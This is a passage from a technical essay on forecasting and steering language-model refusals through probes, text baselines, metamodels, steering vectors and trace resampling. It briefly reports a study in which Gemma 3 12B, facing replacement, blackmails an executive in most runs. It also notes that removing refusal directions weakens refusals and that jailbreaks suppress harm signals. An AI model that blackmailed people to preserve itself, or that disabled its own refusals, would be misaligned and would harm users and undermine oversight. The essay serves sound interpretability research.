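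The best possible Brier score is easy to estimate. Two runs of the same request differ with probability 2p(1 − p), so a researcher can run every request twice and halve the fraction of pairs that disagree. In the example, 8.5% of pairs would disagree. The accuracy ceiling is harder to estimate because small samples exaggerate how lopsided a request's outcomes are. Five runs of a request with a propensity of 0.5 can't split more evenly than three to two, and the larger side averages 69% of the runs. Using 69% as the ceiling would overstate it by 19 points.

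If a readout appears to exceed its ceiling by a clear margin, the most likely explanation is a mistake, such as recording the activations after the first output token.

Real probes can score almost perfectly on greedy labels. Howard and colleagues trained one for each of their seven models on 1,000 greedy responses, using the activations at the last prompt token. The AUROC for predicting a greedy refusal was between 0.992 and 0.996. They measured this on the same 500 prompts they used to choose the layer, so the scores may be slightly too high. More importantly, half of those prompts were harmful and half were benign, so a probe that detected only harm could also have done well.

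### Harmfulness can pass for refusal

Suppose a test set has 500 harmful requests and 500 harmless ones, and the model refuses 95% of the harmful requests and 5% of the harmless ones. A perfect harm detector would forecast refusal with an AUROC of 0.95, even if it used no information about this model. It would be wrong about all 50 exceptions (the harmful requests that the model answers and the harmless ones that it refuses), and those errors would show that it tracks harm rather than refusal.

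Researchers often use labels that mark prompts as harmful or harmless. *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (2026) computes its refusal direction from 450 prompts of each kind, using the method of Arditi and colleagues. The direction gets its name because adding it to the activations can make a model refuse, but the labels record which dataset each prompt came from. Goel and colleagues started from the same kind of labels but checked their direction against how the models responded to distress disclosures, which is a much better test of a forecast.

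Howard and colleagues' comparisons show that a harm score can be a poor substitute for a refusal forecast, even when it comes from the target model's own activations. One of their baselines used those activations, taken at the last prompt token, to flag harmful prompts. On JailbreakBench, which pairs harmful requests with benign ones, it flagged between 61% and 77% of the requests that the models did not refuse under greedy decoding. Shieldstral, a separate model that classifies the text of the prompt, flagged 40% to 53% of them. A stricter threshold would have reduced these false alarms but missed some refusals, so the figures don't measure how well either score ranks requests.

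#### Separating the two inside the model

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, compared activations at two places: the last token of the user's instruction, and the last token of the whole prompt, after the template markers. At each place they located one cluster of harmful instructions that the model refused and another of harmless instructions that it accepted. These clusters differ in both harmfulness and behaviour, so on their own they can't show which of the two the activations reflect. To distinguish them, the researchers checked where the exceptions fell, namely harmful instructions that the model accepted and harmless ones that it refused.

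At the end of the instruction, the activations grouped instructions by harmfulness. Harmful instructions that the model accepted lay closer to the harmful ones it refused, and harmless instructions that it refused lay closer to the harmless ones it accepted. At the end of the prompt, the activations instead grouped instructions by whether the model refused them. The template markers themselves seem to matter, since Zhao and colleagues also observed that a model may stop refusing a prompt when they remove the marker that closes the user's turn.

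The directions for harmfulness and refusal had a cosine similarity of only about 0.1 in Llama 2. To check that they have different effects, the researchers followed an instruction with a question about whether that instruction could cause harm, and told the model to reply "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise. When the instruction was harmless, so that the reply should have been "No", adding the harmfulness direction changed it to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No". *HARC* (2026) also treats harmfulness and refusal as separable directions, and reports that jailbreaks work by suppressing them before the model responds.

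This suggests that a probe trained on refusal labels at the end of the prompt can pick up something closer to propensity than to harm. But position alone doesn't guarantee this, because Llorente-Saguer's harm directions worked at the last prompt token as well as on the tokens of the request. Both kinds of information are therefore available at the end of the prompt, and a probe will use whichever helps predict its labels.

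The simplest safeguard is to calculate the AUROC separately for harmful and harmless requests. Within either group, a yes-or-no harm detector scores 0.5. A graded harm score could exceed that because models may refuse the worst requests more often, so it helps to match requests on rated severity too. Such a test should include the chlorine translation. If the model refuses it half the time and refuses an equally alarming essay question on nearly every run, a harm readout would give them similar scores, while a propensity readout would score the essay question higher.

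A readout that passes may still be tracking wording. Among both harmful and harmless requests, those a model accepts could differ in style from those it refuses. Checking for this requires predictors that work from the text.

### Predictors that use only the text

A model's weights and the prompt together fix its propensity to refuse, so someone who had studied the model thoroughly could in principle match any readout of its activations by reading the request. When a readout beats a text classifier, the advantage comes from information that was already in the request but that the model's processing made easier to extract. The size of the gap depends on how good the text classifier is.

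*The Instability of Safety* reports a logistic regression that predicted which prompts would be unstable using only surface properties, such as word count, average word length and the number of sensitive terms. It reached an AUROC of 0.73, so someone could partly forecast even which requests are borderline without running the model. Prompts with words like "bomb" tended to be more stable.

Kazei made the comparison for refusals of factual questions. Besides the probe, he fitted four predictors with no access to activations. One used word frequencies, another used numerical features of the question, and the other two added its subject area and its expected difficulty. Qwen3-1.7B refused with "I don't know" only on questions about events after its training data ended, and nearly all of those questions named a year. A text classifier could therefore learn a lot from the year.

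The probe still separated refusals from wrong answers better than the best of the four baselines, by 7.4 percentage points on Qwen3-1.7B and 16.3 on Gemma 2 2B. When the Qwen test was restricted to questions about later events, so that the date alone could not separate the two groups, the margin was 9.6 points. On Llama 3.2 3B the margin was 2.2 points, which was within the variation between test splits. Kazei warns that choosing the best of 29 layers for the probe could by itself produce a margin of a couple of points.

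Llama refused 475 of the 487 later-event questions that it failed to answer correctly, which left only 12 wrong answers to tell apart from refusals. The small margin on these questions therefore doesn't mean that Llama's activations hold less information about refusal. When Kazei trained a refusal probe for the same model on two other question sets, PopQA and TriviaQA, the probe beat the text baselines by 18 to 25 points. So the margin depends on how much refusals vary in ways that the question text doesn't predict.

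Kazei concludes that refusing is a decision the model makes and that the late activations are the computation producing it. The margins support a weaker claim, because all the runs used greedy decoding. Rounding aside, each question therefore had a refusal propensity of 0 or 1, and the probe predicted those propensities better than word counts and question features did. A stronger predictor given the same questions might have matched the probe, perhaps by recognising which topics a small model would treat as unknown.

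A fair text baseline needs the same training requests and labels as the probe, and it needs all the text the model had processed. The value-conflict study in *Constitutional Value Potentials* (2026) gives its bag-of-words baseline all of that text. If system prompts vary and the baseline receives only the user's message, the probe will win simply because it draws on more information. In the Black Forest cake example, a classifier that never receives the system prompt cannot predict the outcome.

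Besides counting words, a researcher can fine-tune a text classifier on the model's past refusals, or show those refusals to a capable language model and ask it to predict new ones. If either method predicts refusals as well as the readout does, we need not assume that the readout has picked up anything beyond what a good reader could infer from the request and the model's record. The readout may still take less compute, which is a good reason to use it. It might also still be measuring the propensity inside the model, but its forecasts wouldn't be evidence of that.

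### Forecasting one model's answers from another's activations

A more demanding baseline forecasts the first model's refusals from the activations of a different model reading the same prompt. The second model cannot contain the first model's choice, so if its activations support equally good forecasts, the original readout's success needs an explanation other than reading that choice. He and Jiralerspong (2026) ran a large experiment of this kind in *Context-Answer Metamodels*, but they forecast the activations of whole answers and did not test refusals.

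Their main subject was Qwen3.5-9B. They gave it 500,000 prompts from a collection of real chats and sampled four answers to each at temperature 1. For each answer they averaged the activation vectors at one middle layer over all T tokens:

A(x, s) = (1/T) Σ a(t)

Here x is the prompt, s is the random seed and a(t) is the vector at token t of the answer. Different seeds give different answers, so each prompt has a distribution of values of A. The researchers trained "metamodels" to forecast this distribution, or just its mean, from the activations that Qwen3.5 computed while processing the prompt.

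They compared four types of model. A linear map and a neural network each gave a point forecast, a single vector for the expected answer. A Gaussian model added an estimate of the spread around the neural network's forecast. A flow model, which learns to turn random noise into plausible answer vectors, could represent distributions of other shapes. The linear map used only the last prompt token, while the others used a summary of the whole prompt.

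#### Accuracy of the forecasts

The researchers scored the mean forecasts by R², which is 1 for a perfect forecast and 0 for one that gives the average answer vector for every prompt. On new chats, the linear map reached 0.784, the neural network 0.874 and the average of the flow model's samples 0.852. Giving the neural network every prompt token raised its score slightly, to 0.881. The linear map did best with little training data but stopped improving much earlier than the others.

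Without further training, the neural network scored 0.731 on WeirdChat, a set of prompts that elicit unexpected behaviour, and 0.684 on a set of instruction-following tasks. Adding prompts helped more than adding samples per prompt, and eight samples gave most of the benefit of 16. These results can help anyone training a refusal probe on a fixed budget, but measuring a model's propensity to refuse a borderline test request still takes many more runs.

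The distribution forecasts also predicted, to some extent, which prompts would produce varied answers. On new chats, the rank correlation between predicted and observed variance was 0.83 for the Gaussian model and 0.69 for the flow model. The Gaussian model overestimated the amount of variation by 53% and the flow model by 30%. On an overall measure of distribution quality, the Gaussian model was slightly better on ordinary chats and the flow model on the two unfamiliar sets.

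The difference between point and distribution forecasts matters when a model refuses a request half the time. Suppose refusals and answers produce two separate groups of vectors. A perfect point forecast would give the mean, which lies between the groups, where there may be no actual responses. A perfect distribution forecast would give both groups equal weight, which amounts to stating that the propensity to refuse is 0.5. Neither would predict which group the next run will fall into.

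He and Jiralerspong then checked whether the forecasts retained information about behaviour. They trained probes on the activations of real WeirdChat answers to detect four overlapping groups of behaviour, including safety failures and deception, then applied the probes to the forecast activations. For all four groups, the neural network's forecasts gave better predictions than probes trained directly on the prompt's activations, though some gains were small. Forecasting the answer's activations first might therefore help predict refusal, but the prediction would still be based only on the prompt, so every possible answer to that prompt would get the same score.

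#### Changing the model that reads the prompt

For the cross-model test, the researchers replaced the prompt activations with those of Qwen2.5-7B, an older model, and trained new metamodels on 100,000 prompts. The neural network forecast Qwen3.5's mean answer activations with an R² of 0.806, compared with 0.856 when it used Qwen3.5's own prompt activations. For Gemma-4-12B, which has a different developer and tokenizer, the R² was 0.819 with Qwen2.5's prompt activations and 0.846 with Gemma's own.

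Qwen2.5's activations could also be used to forecast how varied Qwen3.5's answers would be. The Gaussian model's forecasts had a rank correlation of 0.77 using Qwen2.5's activations and 0.83 using Qwen3.5's own. For Gemma 4, variance forecasts were poor whichever model's activations were used. The Gaussian model's correlation was close to zero, and the flow model's was 0.34 using Qwen2.5's activations and 0.37 using Gemma's.

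Most of what the metamodels predicted must therefore have come from the prompt and from what they had learned about the target model from 100,000 examples of its behaviour. A metamodel that uses Qwen2.5 can learn how Qwen3.5 tends to answer a certain kind of request, so it can forecast that disposition without reading any of Qwen3.5's state.

The results don't show that Qwen3.5's own activations lack information about its propensities, since two models can represent much the same information. The remaining gap of 0.05 in R² doesn't measure Qwen3.5's private information, because the two versions also differed in the layer and the size of the vectors. R² for whole answers is also a poor measure of how well a metamodel forecasts refusal. An answer about tax differs from one about cooking in almost every respect, so a metamodel could score well by forecasting the topic, while a change from answering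 to refusing on a few requests would barely affect the score.

Refusal might transfer less well than topic, because developers train their models to refuse different things. In Kazei's tests, Llama refused nearly all the questions about later events that it couldn't answer correctly, while Qwen refused only about a third. The direct test would be to train two probes to predict the target model's refusals, one from the target's own activations and the other from a second model's. If the first probe did clearly better, especially on borderline requests, that would be decent evidence that its forecast depends on something specific to the target. This could still be the target's propensity to refuse rather than a decision it has already made.

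### Tools that read activations against a reader with the transcript

In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested whether tools that read activations help explain a model's behaviour. Their system, CHIVE, looks for unexpected behaviour by sampling 30 responses to each prompt. An investigating model then edits the prompt in various ways, samples new responses, and measures how often the behaviour still occurs.

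In one case, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 responses. The function's parameters were called "max" and "min", but the function could return values above "max". After the investigator renamed the parameters "a" and "b", the mistake appeared in 1 of 30 responses.

From such experiments, the researchers wrote claims that a particular edit would change how often a behaviour occurred. They counted a claim as true if the edit had moved the rate by at least 50 percentage points and false if it had moved it by no more than 15. A predictor, usually Claude Opus 4.8, received the original transcript and one claim, and estimated the probability that the claim was true. In some conditions, it could also consult one of three tools:

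- An activation oracle, which is a model trained to answer questions about another model's activations.
- A natural-language autoencoder, which describes an activation vector in words.
- A sparse autoencoder, which breaks the vector into a small number of labelled features.

On 1,294 claims about Gemma, Opus had an AUROC of 0.814 with the transcript alone and 0.810, 0.808 and 0.812 with the three tools. GPT-5.5 showed the same pattern, and Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 0.793 to 0.654 with the natural-language autoencoder. The tools didn't help with Qwen3-8B as the target either, and giving Opus more tool calls made no real difference.

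The predictors used the tools and sometimes benefited. In one case, the natural-language autoencoder's descriptions helped Opus recognise that Gemma was repeating a memorised association. In another, they pointed Opus towards a famous streamer's name when Gemma had copied a default value from elsewhere in the prompt. The descriptions usually mentioned both the relevant feature of the prompt and the behaviour, but they stated that one caused the other for only 3 of 479 true claims. Most of the weaker clues were already visible in the transcript.

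The comparison matters when someone uses such a tool on a refusal and reports that the model "decided the request was dangerous", because a careful reader of the chlorine request might have guessed the same thing. In a post on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog, Karvonen and colleagues note that most case studies in system cards, the reports that accompany new models, lack a comparison with someone who reads only the transcript. They recommend treating causal claims based on the tools' outputs as suggestive at most.

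CHIVE does not show that refusal probes are useless, or that activations contain nothing beyond the text. Its predictors had to forecast the effects of editing a prompt rather than refusals, and the transcript included the model's response, which is not available when forecasting a refusal. The tools were also general-purpose, while a probe trained on a model's own refusals is built for a much narrower task. Kazei's results suggest that such a probe can beat at least simple text baselines.

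A second experiment by the same researchers comes closer to the idea of reading a model's own choice. They trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to predict how edits to a prompt would change a model's behaviour. Each model was trained to predict its own behaviour in one version and the other model's in another. If a model could use private information about its own workings, it should have predicted itself better than the other model could with the same training, but the other model did just as well. This counts against privileged access in these two small models on this task, though a model may fail to report information that a probe could extract from its activations.

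## Changing the internal state to test whether it controls the response

A probe that beats every text baseline has found information in the model's activations, but the model might not use that information when it responds. Suppose most refused requests in a training set are about chemistry. A probe could forecast refusals from a signal for chemistry even if the model's refusals depended on a separate signal for danger. *Representation Without Control* (2026) warns that readable signals may be epiphenomenal, meaning they accompany a behaviour without helping to cause it.

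Researchers can test whether a signal controls the response by steering, which means changing the signal while the model runs. If adding the chemistry signal to a history question has no effect on refusals, but adding the danger signal makes the model refuse, then only the danger signal looks like a cause of refusal.

### Building a steering vector

The usual steering vector comes from runs sorted by outcome. Let μ₊ be the average activation vector for requests that the model went on to refuse, and μ₋ the average for requests that it answered, both from the same layer and token position. The difference-of-means vector is

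v = μ₊ − μ₋

During a new run, the researcher replaces the activation vector h with

h′ = h + αv

A positive α pushes the model towards refusal, and a negative α pushes it away. At α = 1, the push equals the distance between the two averages. Arditi and colleagues computed a vector of this type, the refusal direction, from harmful and harmless instructions. Removing such directions can weaken refusals, although *Beyond a Single Direction* (Yang, Meier and colleagues, 2026) found that refusal in a reasoning model also depends on the written reasoning trace.

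A trained probe's weights are often a poor choice for steering. Suppose that refused and answered requests differ by one unit, on average, in each of two activation values, and that within each group the values are uncorrelated, with variances of 1 and 4. The best linear classifier divides each difference by its variance, which gives weights of 1 and 0.25, because the second value is less reliable. But moving an average answered request to the average of the refused ones requires changing both values by one unit.

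Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, used three models to test a range of directions between these two extremes. For a fair comparison, they adjusted each push to disturb the model's predictions on neutral text by the same amount. For truthfulness and sentiment, the best steering direction was closer to the difference of means than the best probing direction was in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept.

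The best layer for probing can also differ from the best layer for steering. *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best* (2026) found that in multimodal models, probes worked best where the information had fully formed, while steering usually worked best earlier, when later layers could still rewrite it. If steering with the best probe at its best layer has no effect, that is only weak evidence that the signal doesn't influence the response.

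### Controls for a steering test

A large steering vector can change behaviour just by damaging the model. On a balanced yes-or-no task, a model that can no longer reason will guess, which flips about half its answers. The researcher therefore needs to compare the steering vector with unrelated vectors of the same length.

Someone also has to check that the responses make sense. In *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026), an automatic checker gave one steering setting a score of 0.276, although 98.3% of the responses were repetition loops.

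If adding v raises the refusal rate and subtracting it lowers the rate, general damage to the model is a less likely explanation. The comparison should use rates over many runs, because the model may refuse a borderline request in one run and answer it in another even without steering.

A harder problem is that steering can put the model in a state that no prompt would produce. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) found that common interventions often do this. In constructed examples, such a state produced the behaviour that the researcher expected, but through pathways that the network did not normally use. Measuring how unusual the state is doesn't solve the problem, because a harmless change can be just as far from the natural range as a misleading one (*Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, 2026).

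### Tool calls forecast before reasoning

In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) applied these methods to a choice that is yes-or-no, like refusal, namely whether a reasoning model calls an external tool, such as a weather lookup, or responds without one. They used the models Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B and the benchmarks When2Call and BFCL. Both benchmarks mix requests that the available tools can handle with requests that they can't.

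The researchers trained logistic-regression probes at nine positions, from just before the reasoning trace to the first token after it. Before any reasoning, the AUROC at the best layer was above 0.9 in all four combinations of model and benchmark, and above 0.95 in three. It dipped at about the 5% point of the trace and was close to 1 by the end.

The forecasts made before reasoning agreed with those made at the end more than 80% of the time. Two unrelated forecasts would agree 51% of the time if each predicted a tool call for 57% of examples, which is about the share of When2Call examples that call for one. The final forecasts matched the model's actual choices almost perfectly, so up to a fifth of the early ones were wrong.

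The dip could occur without the model reconsidering whether to refuse. Each token's activations also have to support predicting the next word of the trace, which might make the early signal harder to read at that position. The signal would not necessarily be lost, because later tokens can still use the prompt's activations through attention.

#### Flip rates

To steer the model, Esakkiraja and colleagues took the difference between mean activations just before reasoning and added or subtracted it at three strengths. Each test used 100 new examples in which the unsteered model had made the opposite choice to the one the steering was meant to produce. The table gives the share of examples in which the choice flipped at the greatest strength.

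| Model | When2Call: call to no call | When2Call: no call to call | BFCL: call to no call | BFCL: no call to call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reasoning on | 49% | 62% | 26% | 53% |
| Qwen3-4B, reasoning off | 18% | 29% | 20% | 27% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, reasoning on | 11% | 21% | 58% | 79% |

(The paper also gives the first figure as 45 out of 100.) At the lowest strength, the flip rates were between 2% and 29%.

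As a control, the researchers steered with a vector of similar size that separated true from false statements in a logic dataset. This flipped no choices in any model or benchmark, which is good evidence that the original vector's direction mattered. A set of random vectors would have been a stronger control than a single unrelated one. The 0% rate also suggests that few of these choices changed by chance between runs.

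The pushes were very large, so the warning about unnatural states applies here. Taken literally, the formula with α = 12 moves the activations by twelve times the average distance between the two groups.

#### How the traces changed

One user asked the model to play the song "Baby Shark", but the only available tool set the volume. Unsteered, Qwen replied that it couldn't play the song. Steered towards a tool call, it wrote that setting the volume might be what the user wanted, and set it to 100. In a test of steering away from a tool call, a user asked for a unisex salon in Pleasanton, and the probe put the probability of a tool call at 0.9992. The steered model wrote nearly three times as much reasoning, including about whether it needed the state as well as the city, and ended by asking for more information.

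Two language model judges compared the steered traces with the originals. They agreed on the category for 58 of Qwen's flips towards a tool call on When2Call. In 53 of these, the steered trace supported the call with invented facts, default values or user wishes. In the other five, it mentioned an obstacle but dismissed it on weak grounds. By contrast, of the 27 flips away from a tool call that the judges agreed on for the same benchmark, 18 mainly showed extra hedging and re-evaluation.

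The reasoning traces often rationalised the flip, but not always. It is also unclear whether the choice caused the reasoning. Changing the activations could make "the user probably wants this" a likely next phrase, and that reasoning could then lead to a tool call.

In all eight comparisons with reasoning on, the examples that flipped had longer unsteered traces, on average, than those that didn't. For Qwen on When2Call, the unsteered traces averaged 420 reasoning tokens for examples that flipped towards a tool call and 158 for those that didn't flip. In one GLM comparison the gap was tiny. If models write more when a case is less clear, steering may mostly have flipped the less clear cases.

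#### When the researchers applied the vector

Esakkiraja and colleagues computed the vector from activations before the response, but they applied it while the model processed the prompt and while it generated every later token. The vector could therefore have flipped the choice by changing the state at the end of the prompt, by changing the reasoning, or by acting directly on the token that opened the tool call. Qwen's choice flipped more often with reasoning on, which fits any of these explanations because a longer response gives the vector more tokens to act on. The experiment shows that the vector can affect the choice but does not isolate the effect of the state before the response.

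### Answers forecast before reasoning

Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, tested five instruction-tuned models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters on four sets of yes-or-no questions. Each prompt ended with "Let's think step by step:", and they recorded the activations at the colon. They again used the difference of means as a vector, and scored each new question by the cosine similarity between its activations and that vector.

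The forecasts were nearly perfect for questions about anachronisms and acceptable social behaviour, with AUROCs of at least 0.988 in every model. AUROCs ranged from 0.81 to 0.96 for sports questions and from 0.69 to 0.88 for logic puzzles. Reasoning improved accuracy most on the logic puzzles, so it makes sense that the models' answers to them were harder to forecast.

To test for causation, the researchers took questions that the model had answered correctly and pushed it along the answer vector towards the wrong answer, using a positive or negative strength as needed. For comparison, they pushed along random vectors of the same length at right angles to the answer vector. The answer vector flipped more answers in every combination of model and task. However, the random vectors' flip rates generally levelled off around 50%, the rate expected from guessing, and at high strengths more and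 more responses had no readable answer. The difference between the answer vector and the random vectors was clearest in the two largest models, where random pushes flipped fewer answers.

Some of the resulting errors were coherent. One model said that Lionel Messi was a basketball player and reasoned correctly from there. Another contradicted itself, saying that limes were the cheapest fruit and then rejecting the statement that they were. Cox and colleagues argue that errors like this one count against the idea that steering works only by changing the reasoning. Incoherence was common. Of the 200 traces they rechecked, their judge had originally classed 108 as having both a false premise and a conclusion that didn't follow.

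The timing problem is worse here than in the tool-call experiment. Cox and colleagues applied the vector only to tokens after the prompt, so they never changed the state that their probe had read. They acknowledge that part of the effect may come from the vector directly influencing the words of the final answer, and they don't claim to have changed an earlier commitment.

Another of their experiments shows more directly that an answer can change even when it could be forecast almost perfectly before the response. They replaced the model's reasoning with an ellipsis or with a misleading argument for the wrong answer. The ellipsis changed at most 20% of answers in 18 of 20 combinations of model and task. On the anachronism questions, where the forecasts were best, the misleading argument changed between 52% and 78% of answers. GPT-5 wrote these arguments, so the result doesn't measure how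 often a model's own reasoning would overturn its early answer.

*Committed Before Reasoning* (Jo, 2026) reports a small experiment that found possible cases of a model overturning an early lean. Jo asked Qwen3-8B whether to walk or drive to a car wash 100 metres away, and it usually recommended walking, which would leave the car at home. A tool that answers questions about activations classified five of six runs that ended with "drive" as leaning towards "walk" just before the model committed to an answer. This evidence is only suggestive, because it comes from six runs and the tool was very sensitive to the wording of its question.

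Cox and colleagues also tested a reasoning model, GPT-OSS-20B. Its activations before reasoning predicted its answers about anachronisms with an AUROC above 0.9, but steering changed those answers barely more than random pushes did.

### Choices that researchers could read but not steer

A 2026 experiment on blackmail distinguishes reading from steering more clearly. Gemma 3 12B played an assistant that was about to be replaced and had learned that an executive was having an affair. At temperature 1, it blackmailed the executive in about two-thirds of runs. Every run used the same prompt, so a readout at the end of the prompt could not have distinguished the runs with blackmail from those without.

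When the reasoning first mentioned the leverage, a probe still couldn't forecast whether the model would blackmail. By the end of the reasoning, it could, with an AUROC of about 0.74. But adding or subtracting the corresponding difference-of-means direction at three layers lowered the blackmail rate from 67% to between 53% and 60%, which was within the noise. Erasing the direction from every layer cut the rate to zero, but only because all the responses became gibberish.

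A direction for "desperate versus calm", built from 20 matched pairs of sentences, worked much better. A moderate push towards calm lowered the blackmail rate to 13%, with every response coherent. An equal push towards desperation raised it to 80%, with 80% of responses coherent. The only comparison with random vectors was at twice that strength, where they broke the model completely.

The experiment shows that a direction can forecast a choice without giving a researcher a usable way to change it. The readable signal could still have influenced the choice. The two directions had a cosine similarity of about 0.75, and the experiment applied them at different layers and scales, so a better-chosen intervention might have changed the choice. Each condition also had only 15 to 20 runs.

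Other experiments have found similar gaps. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) studied errors on medical questions and found a correlation of −0.002 between the probe's confidence in a case and the effect of steering on that case. The probe's confidence therefore did not predict how much effect steering would have.

Kompella and Mahajan (2026), in *Decided Upstream, Written Late*, found a gap between detecting refusal and causing it in Sarvam-30B, a reasoning model for English and Indian languages. They computed a harm direction from harmful and benign prompts and a refusal direction from refusals and answers. The two were nearly at right angles. Adding the harm direction at every generated token made the model refuse 65% of the malicious requests it had previously answered, against about 13% for a random vector, and only 4% of benign requests. The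 refusal direction separated refusals from answers well but produced at most one refusal in five attempts. Five attempts are very few, but the direction for the request's harmfulness seems to have controlled refusal better in this model.

### Predicting a behaviour and detecting it

A steering vector may also fail because it comes from text in which the behaviour has already happened. *Predicting Future Behaviors in Reasoning Models Enables Better Steering* (Kortukov, Komorowski and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes features that predict a behaviour from features that detect it in existing text. Activations recorded after a model has written "I can't help with that" will contain features that detect refusal, but those features may be absent while the model is still reasoning about the request.

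The researchers tested this in four reasoning models on six behaviours, including refusal. After each sentence of a response, they sampled ten continuations to estimate how likely the behaviour was from that point. They trained one set of probes to predict these probabilities from activations throughout the response, and another using only activations from the final answer.

Probes of the first type correctly predicted the more likely outcome in 64% to 91% of cases, and did best on refusal. The final-answer probes forecast less accurately during the reasoning, especially early on, and caught up only in the final answer, when the behaviour was already in the text. Standard steering vectors often come from completed responses, so they may target features that detect a behaviour rather than features that lead to it.

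A refusal probe avoids this problem if it is trained on activations from the end of the prompt to predict later outcomes, because no refusal exists yet for it to detect. The vectors in the tool-call and yes-or-no experiments also avoid it. The blackmail vector may not, because it came from the end of the reasoning, which may already have mentioned the plan.

Kortukov and colleagues then used their predictors to control the models. At each step, the model wrote several candidate sentences, and the method kept the one the predictor scored highest or lowest for the target behaviour. This lowered the rate at which DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B answered requests in the refusal test from 70% to 29%, or raised it to 90%, and the text stayed coherent. In GPT-OSS-20B, ordinary steering broke nearly all the responses on the same test, while sentence selection still worked.

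This is a useful way to control a model, but it works by selecting text that makes the outcome more likely, not by changing the activations directly. A good enough predictor could select such text even if the model made no use of the feature being read. Kortukov and colleagues suggest that the predictive features capture the model's intentions, but their results show only that these features carry information about the future outcome.

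### What a flip establishes

If changing the activations along the readout's direction flips the response, and the flip survives the controls, then that direction can affect the response, at least in the altered state, and is not merely correlated with it. But several of the things a refusal score might track are causes of refusal, and changing any of them could flip the response.

A model's representation of a feature of the request can affect whether it refuses. Sarvam-30B refused more often when Kompella and Mahajan strengthened its harm signal, but representing a request as harmful is different from deciding to refuse it. Cox and colleagues similarly think their own directions represent general concepts, such as "implausible" or "anachronistic", that determine the answer to a particular question, rather than a dedicated signal for the answer itself.

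A bias can also cause a response. In the earlier example with "Sorry" and "Sure", suppose "Sure" is one point ahead and a push puts "Sorry" one point ahead instead. At temperature 1, the chance of opening with "Sorry" rises from 27% to 73%. Under greedy decoding, the same push raises it from 0% to 100%. A researcher using greedy decoding would therefore record a complete reversal, even though the original state only slightly favored "Sure".

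If steering shifts the odds, it should have the most effect on uncertain cases. Adding 2 to the log-odds of refusal, log(p/(1 − p)), raises the propensity p from 0.5 to 0.88, but from 0.02 to only 0.13. Sadeghi and Becker found a pattern like this when they steered models towards saying "I don't know". Among questions that a model got wrong, steering raised abstention by 2 to 5 percentage points where the model had given the same wrong answer in at least four of five samples, and by 18 to 44 points where it had done so in at most two.

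An earlier decision would also be a cause, so reversing it should change the response. But all these accounts predict that change, so observing it can't show which one is right. Similarly, turning up the heating in a meeting may lead more people to vote to finish early, but that wouldn't mean they had voted when the room got warm.

If adding a vector to the activations fails to flip the response, that does not show that the outcome was already settled. The vector might be wrong or act at the wrong layer, or later layers might undo the change. Son and colleagues found that adding refusal directions increased refusals strongly in Llama models but less so in Qwen and Gemma models. That difference alone is a poor reason to conclude that Gemma models make firmer decisions.

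### A cleaner test

A better experiment would alter the activations only at the last prompt token. The researcher would first measure the refusal propensity of each request, including borderline ones such as the chlorine translation. They would then make the change, generate many responses, and compare the refusal rates. Later tokens could still draw on the altered state through attention, but the researcher would not intervene directly while the model generated the trace or the answer.

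Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *One Token Can Be Enough*, show that such brief steering can work. When they steered only the last prompt token of a request for drug-synthesis instructions, the model opened with "Sorry" and continued to refuse. In tests on four models and five tasks, steering one token often had much of the effect of steering every token. It could also influence the format of a final answer given after long reasoning. The result may not hold for every model, since in Sarvam-30B the effect of adding the harm direction in a single pass faded before the last layer.

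The altered state should also be one that the model could reach naturally. Instead of adding a large vector, a researcher can copy in activations from another run, called the donor. *When do stored facts become available in looped transformers?* (2026) does this with models that answer questions by following a chain of facts. Copying in activations from a donor with a different intermediate fact redirected the final answer. When the donor had reached the same intermediate fact as the original run by another route, the model kept its original answer in more than 98% of cases.

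For refusal, the researcher could avoid importing the donor's topic by copying only the component of the activations that the readout measures. A donor with a very different refusal propensity should then change the refusal rate, while one with the same propensity but a different topic should leave it roughly unchanged. If the rate followed the donor's propensity across many topics, that would greatly strengthen the case that the readout had found something the model uses to set its propensity.

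Even then, it would be unclear what sustains the effect through the response. Zhu and Zhu point out that their experiments can't distinguish a lasting internal state from the influence of the words the steered model writes. One way to separate them is to append the first few words of a steered response to the original prompt and let the unsteered model continue. If it refuses as often as the steered model did, the words are enough to sustain the effect. If it refuses less often, the altered internal state at the prompt was still contributing.

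## Finding when the outcome is settled in models that reason first

A reasoning model may write hundreds of tokens before it responds, and the sampler draws each of them at random. A researcher can find out which draws affected the outcome by cutting the trace of a finished run at successive points and letting the model continue from each cut many times.

### Cutting the trace and resampling the rest

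Suppose a reasoning model refuses the chlorine translation after a trace of 40 sentences. The researcher cuts the trace after its first sentence, samples 20 continuations from the prompt and that sentence (each containing the rest of a trace and a response), and counts the refusals. They repeat this with the first two sentences, the first three, and so on. The fraction of refusals at each cut estimates p(x, t), the probability of refusal given the prompt and the first t tokens of output. The settling point is the earliest cut from which this probability stays close to 0 or 1 until the end of the run.

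Checking a 95% threshold takes many samples. Ten refusals in ten continuations are still compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with a refusal probability as low as 74%, and ruling out probabilities below 95% takes 59 refusals in a row. With 40 cuts, that comes to 2,360 continuations for a single trace. Testing a few widely spaced cuts with a handful of samples each, then sampling heavily where the fraction of refusals changes, takes fewer continuations but can miss a brief reversal between two cuts.

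Kortukov and colleagues used this method to label their training data. *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (2024) describes a version for single tokens. At each position, it samples completions from each token the model might have written instead and weights the outcomes by that token's probability. A forking token is one whose replacement would lead to a very different outcome, as replacing "Sorry" with "Sure" might.

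Many studies cut the reasoning trace short and make the model answer at once. This forced answering takes much less compute than resampling the rest of the trace, but it measures what the model would answer if it stopped reasoning there. If a model favours refusing after ten sentences but would find a reason to help in half of its natural continuations, forced answering could give a refusal every time, while resampling would put the probability of refusal at 0.5.

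### Splitting the variance

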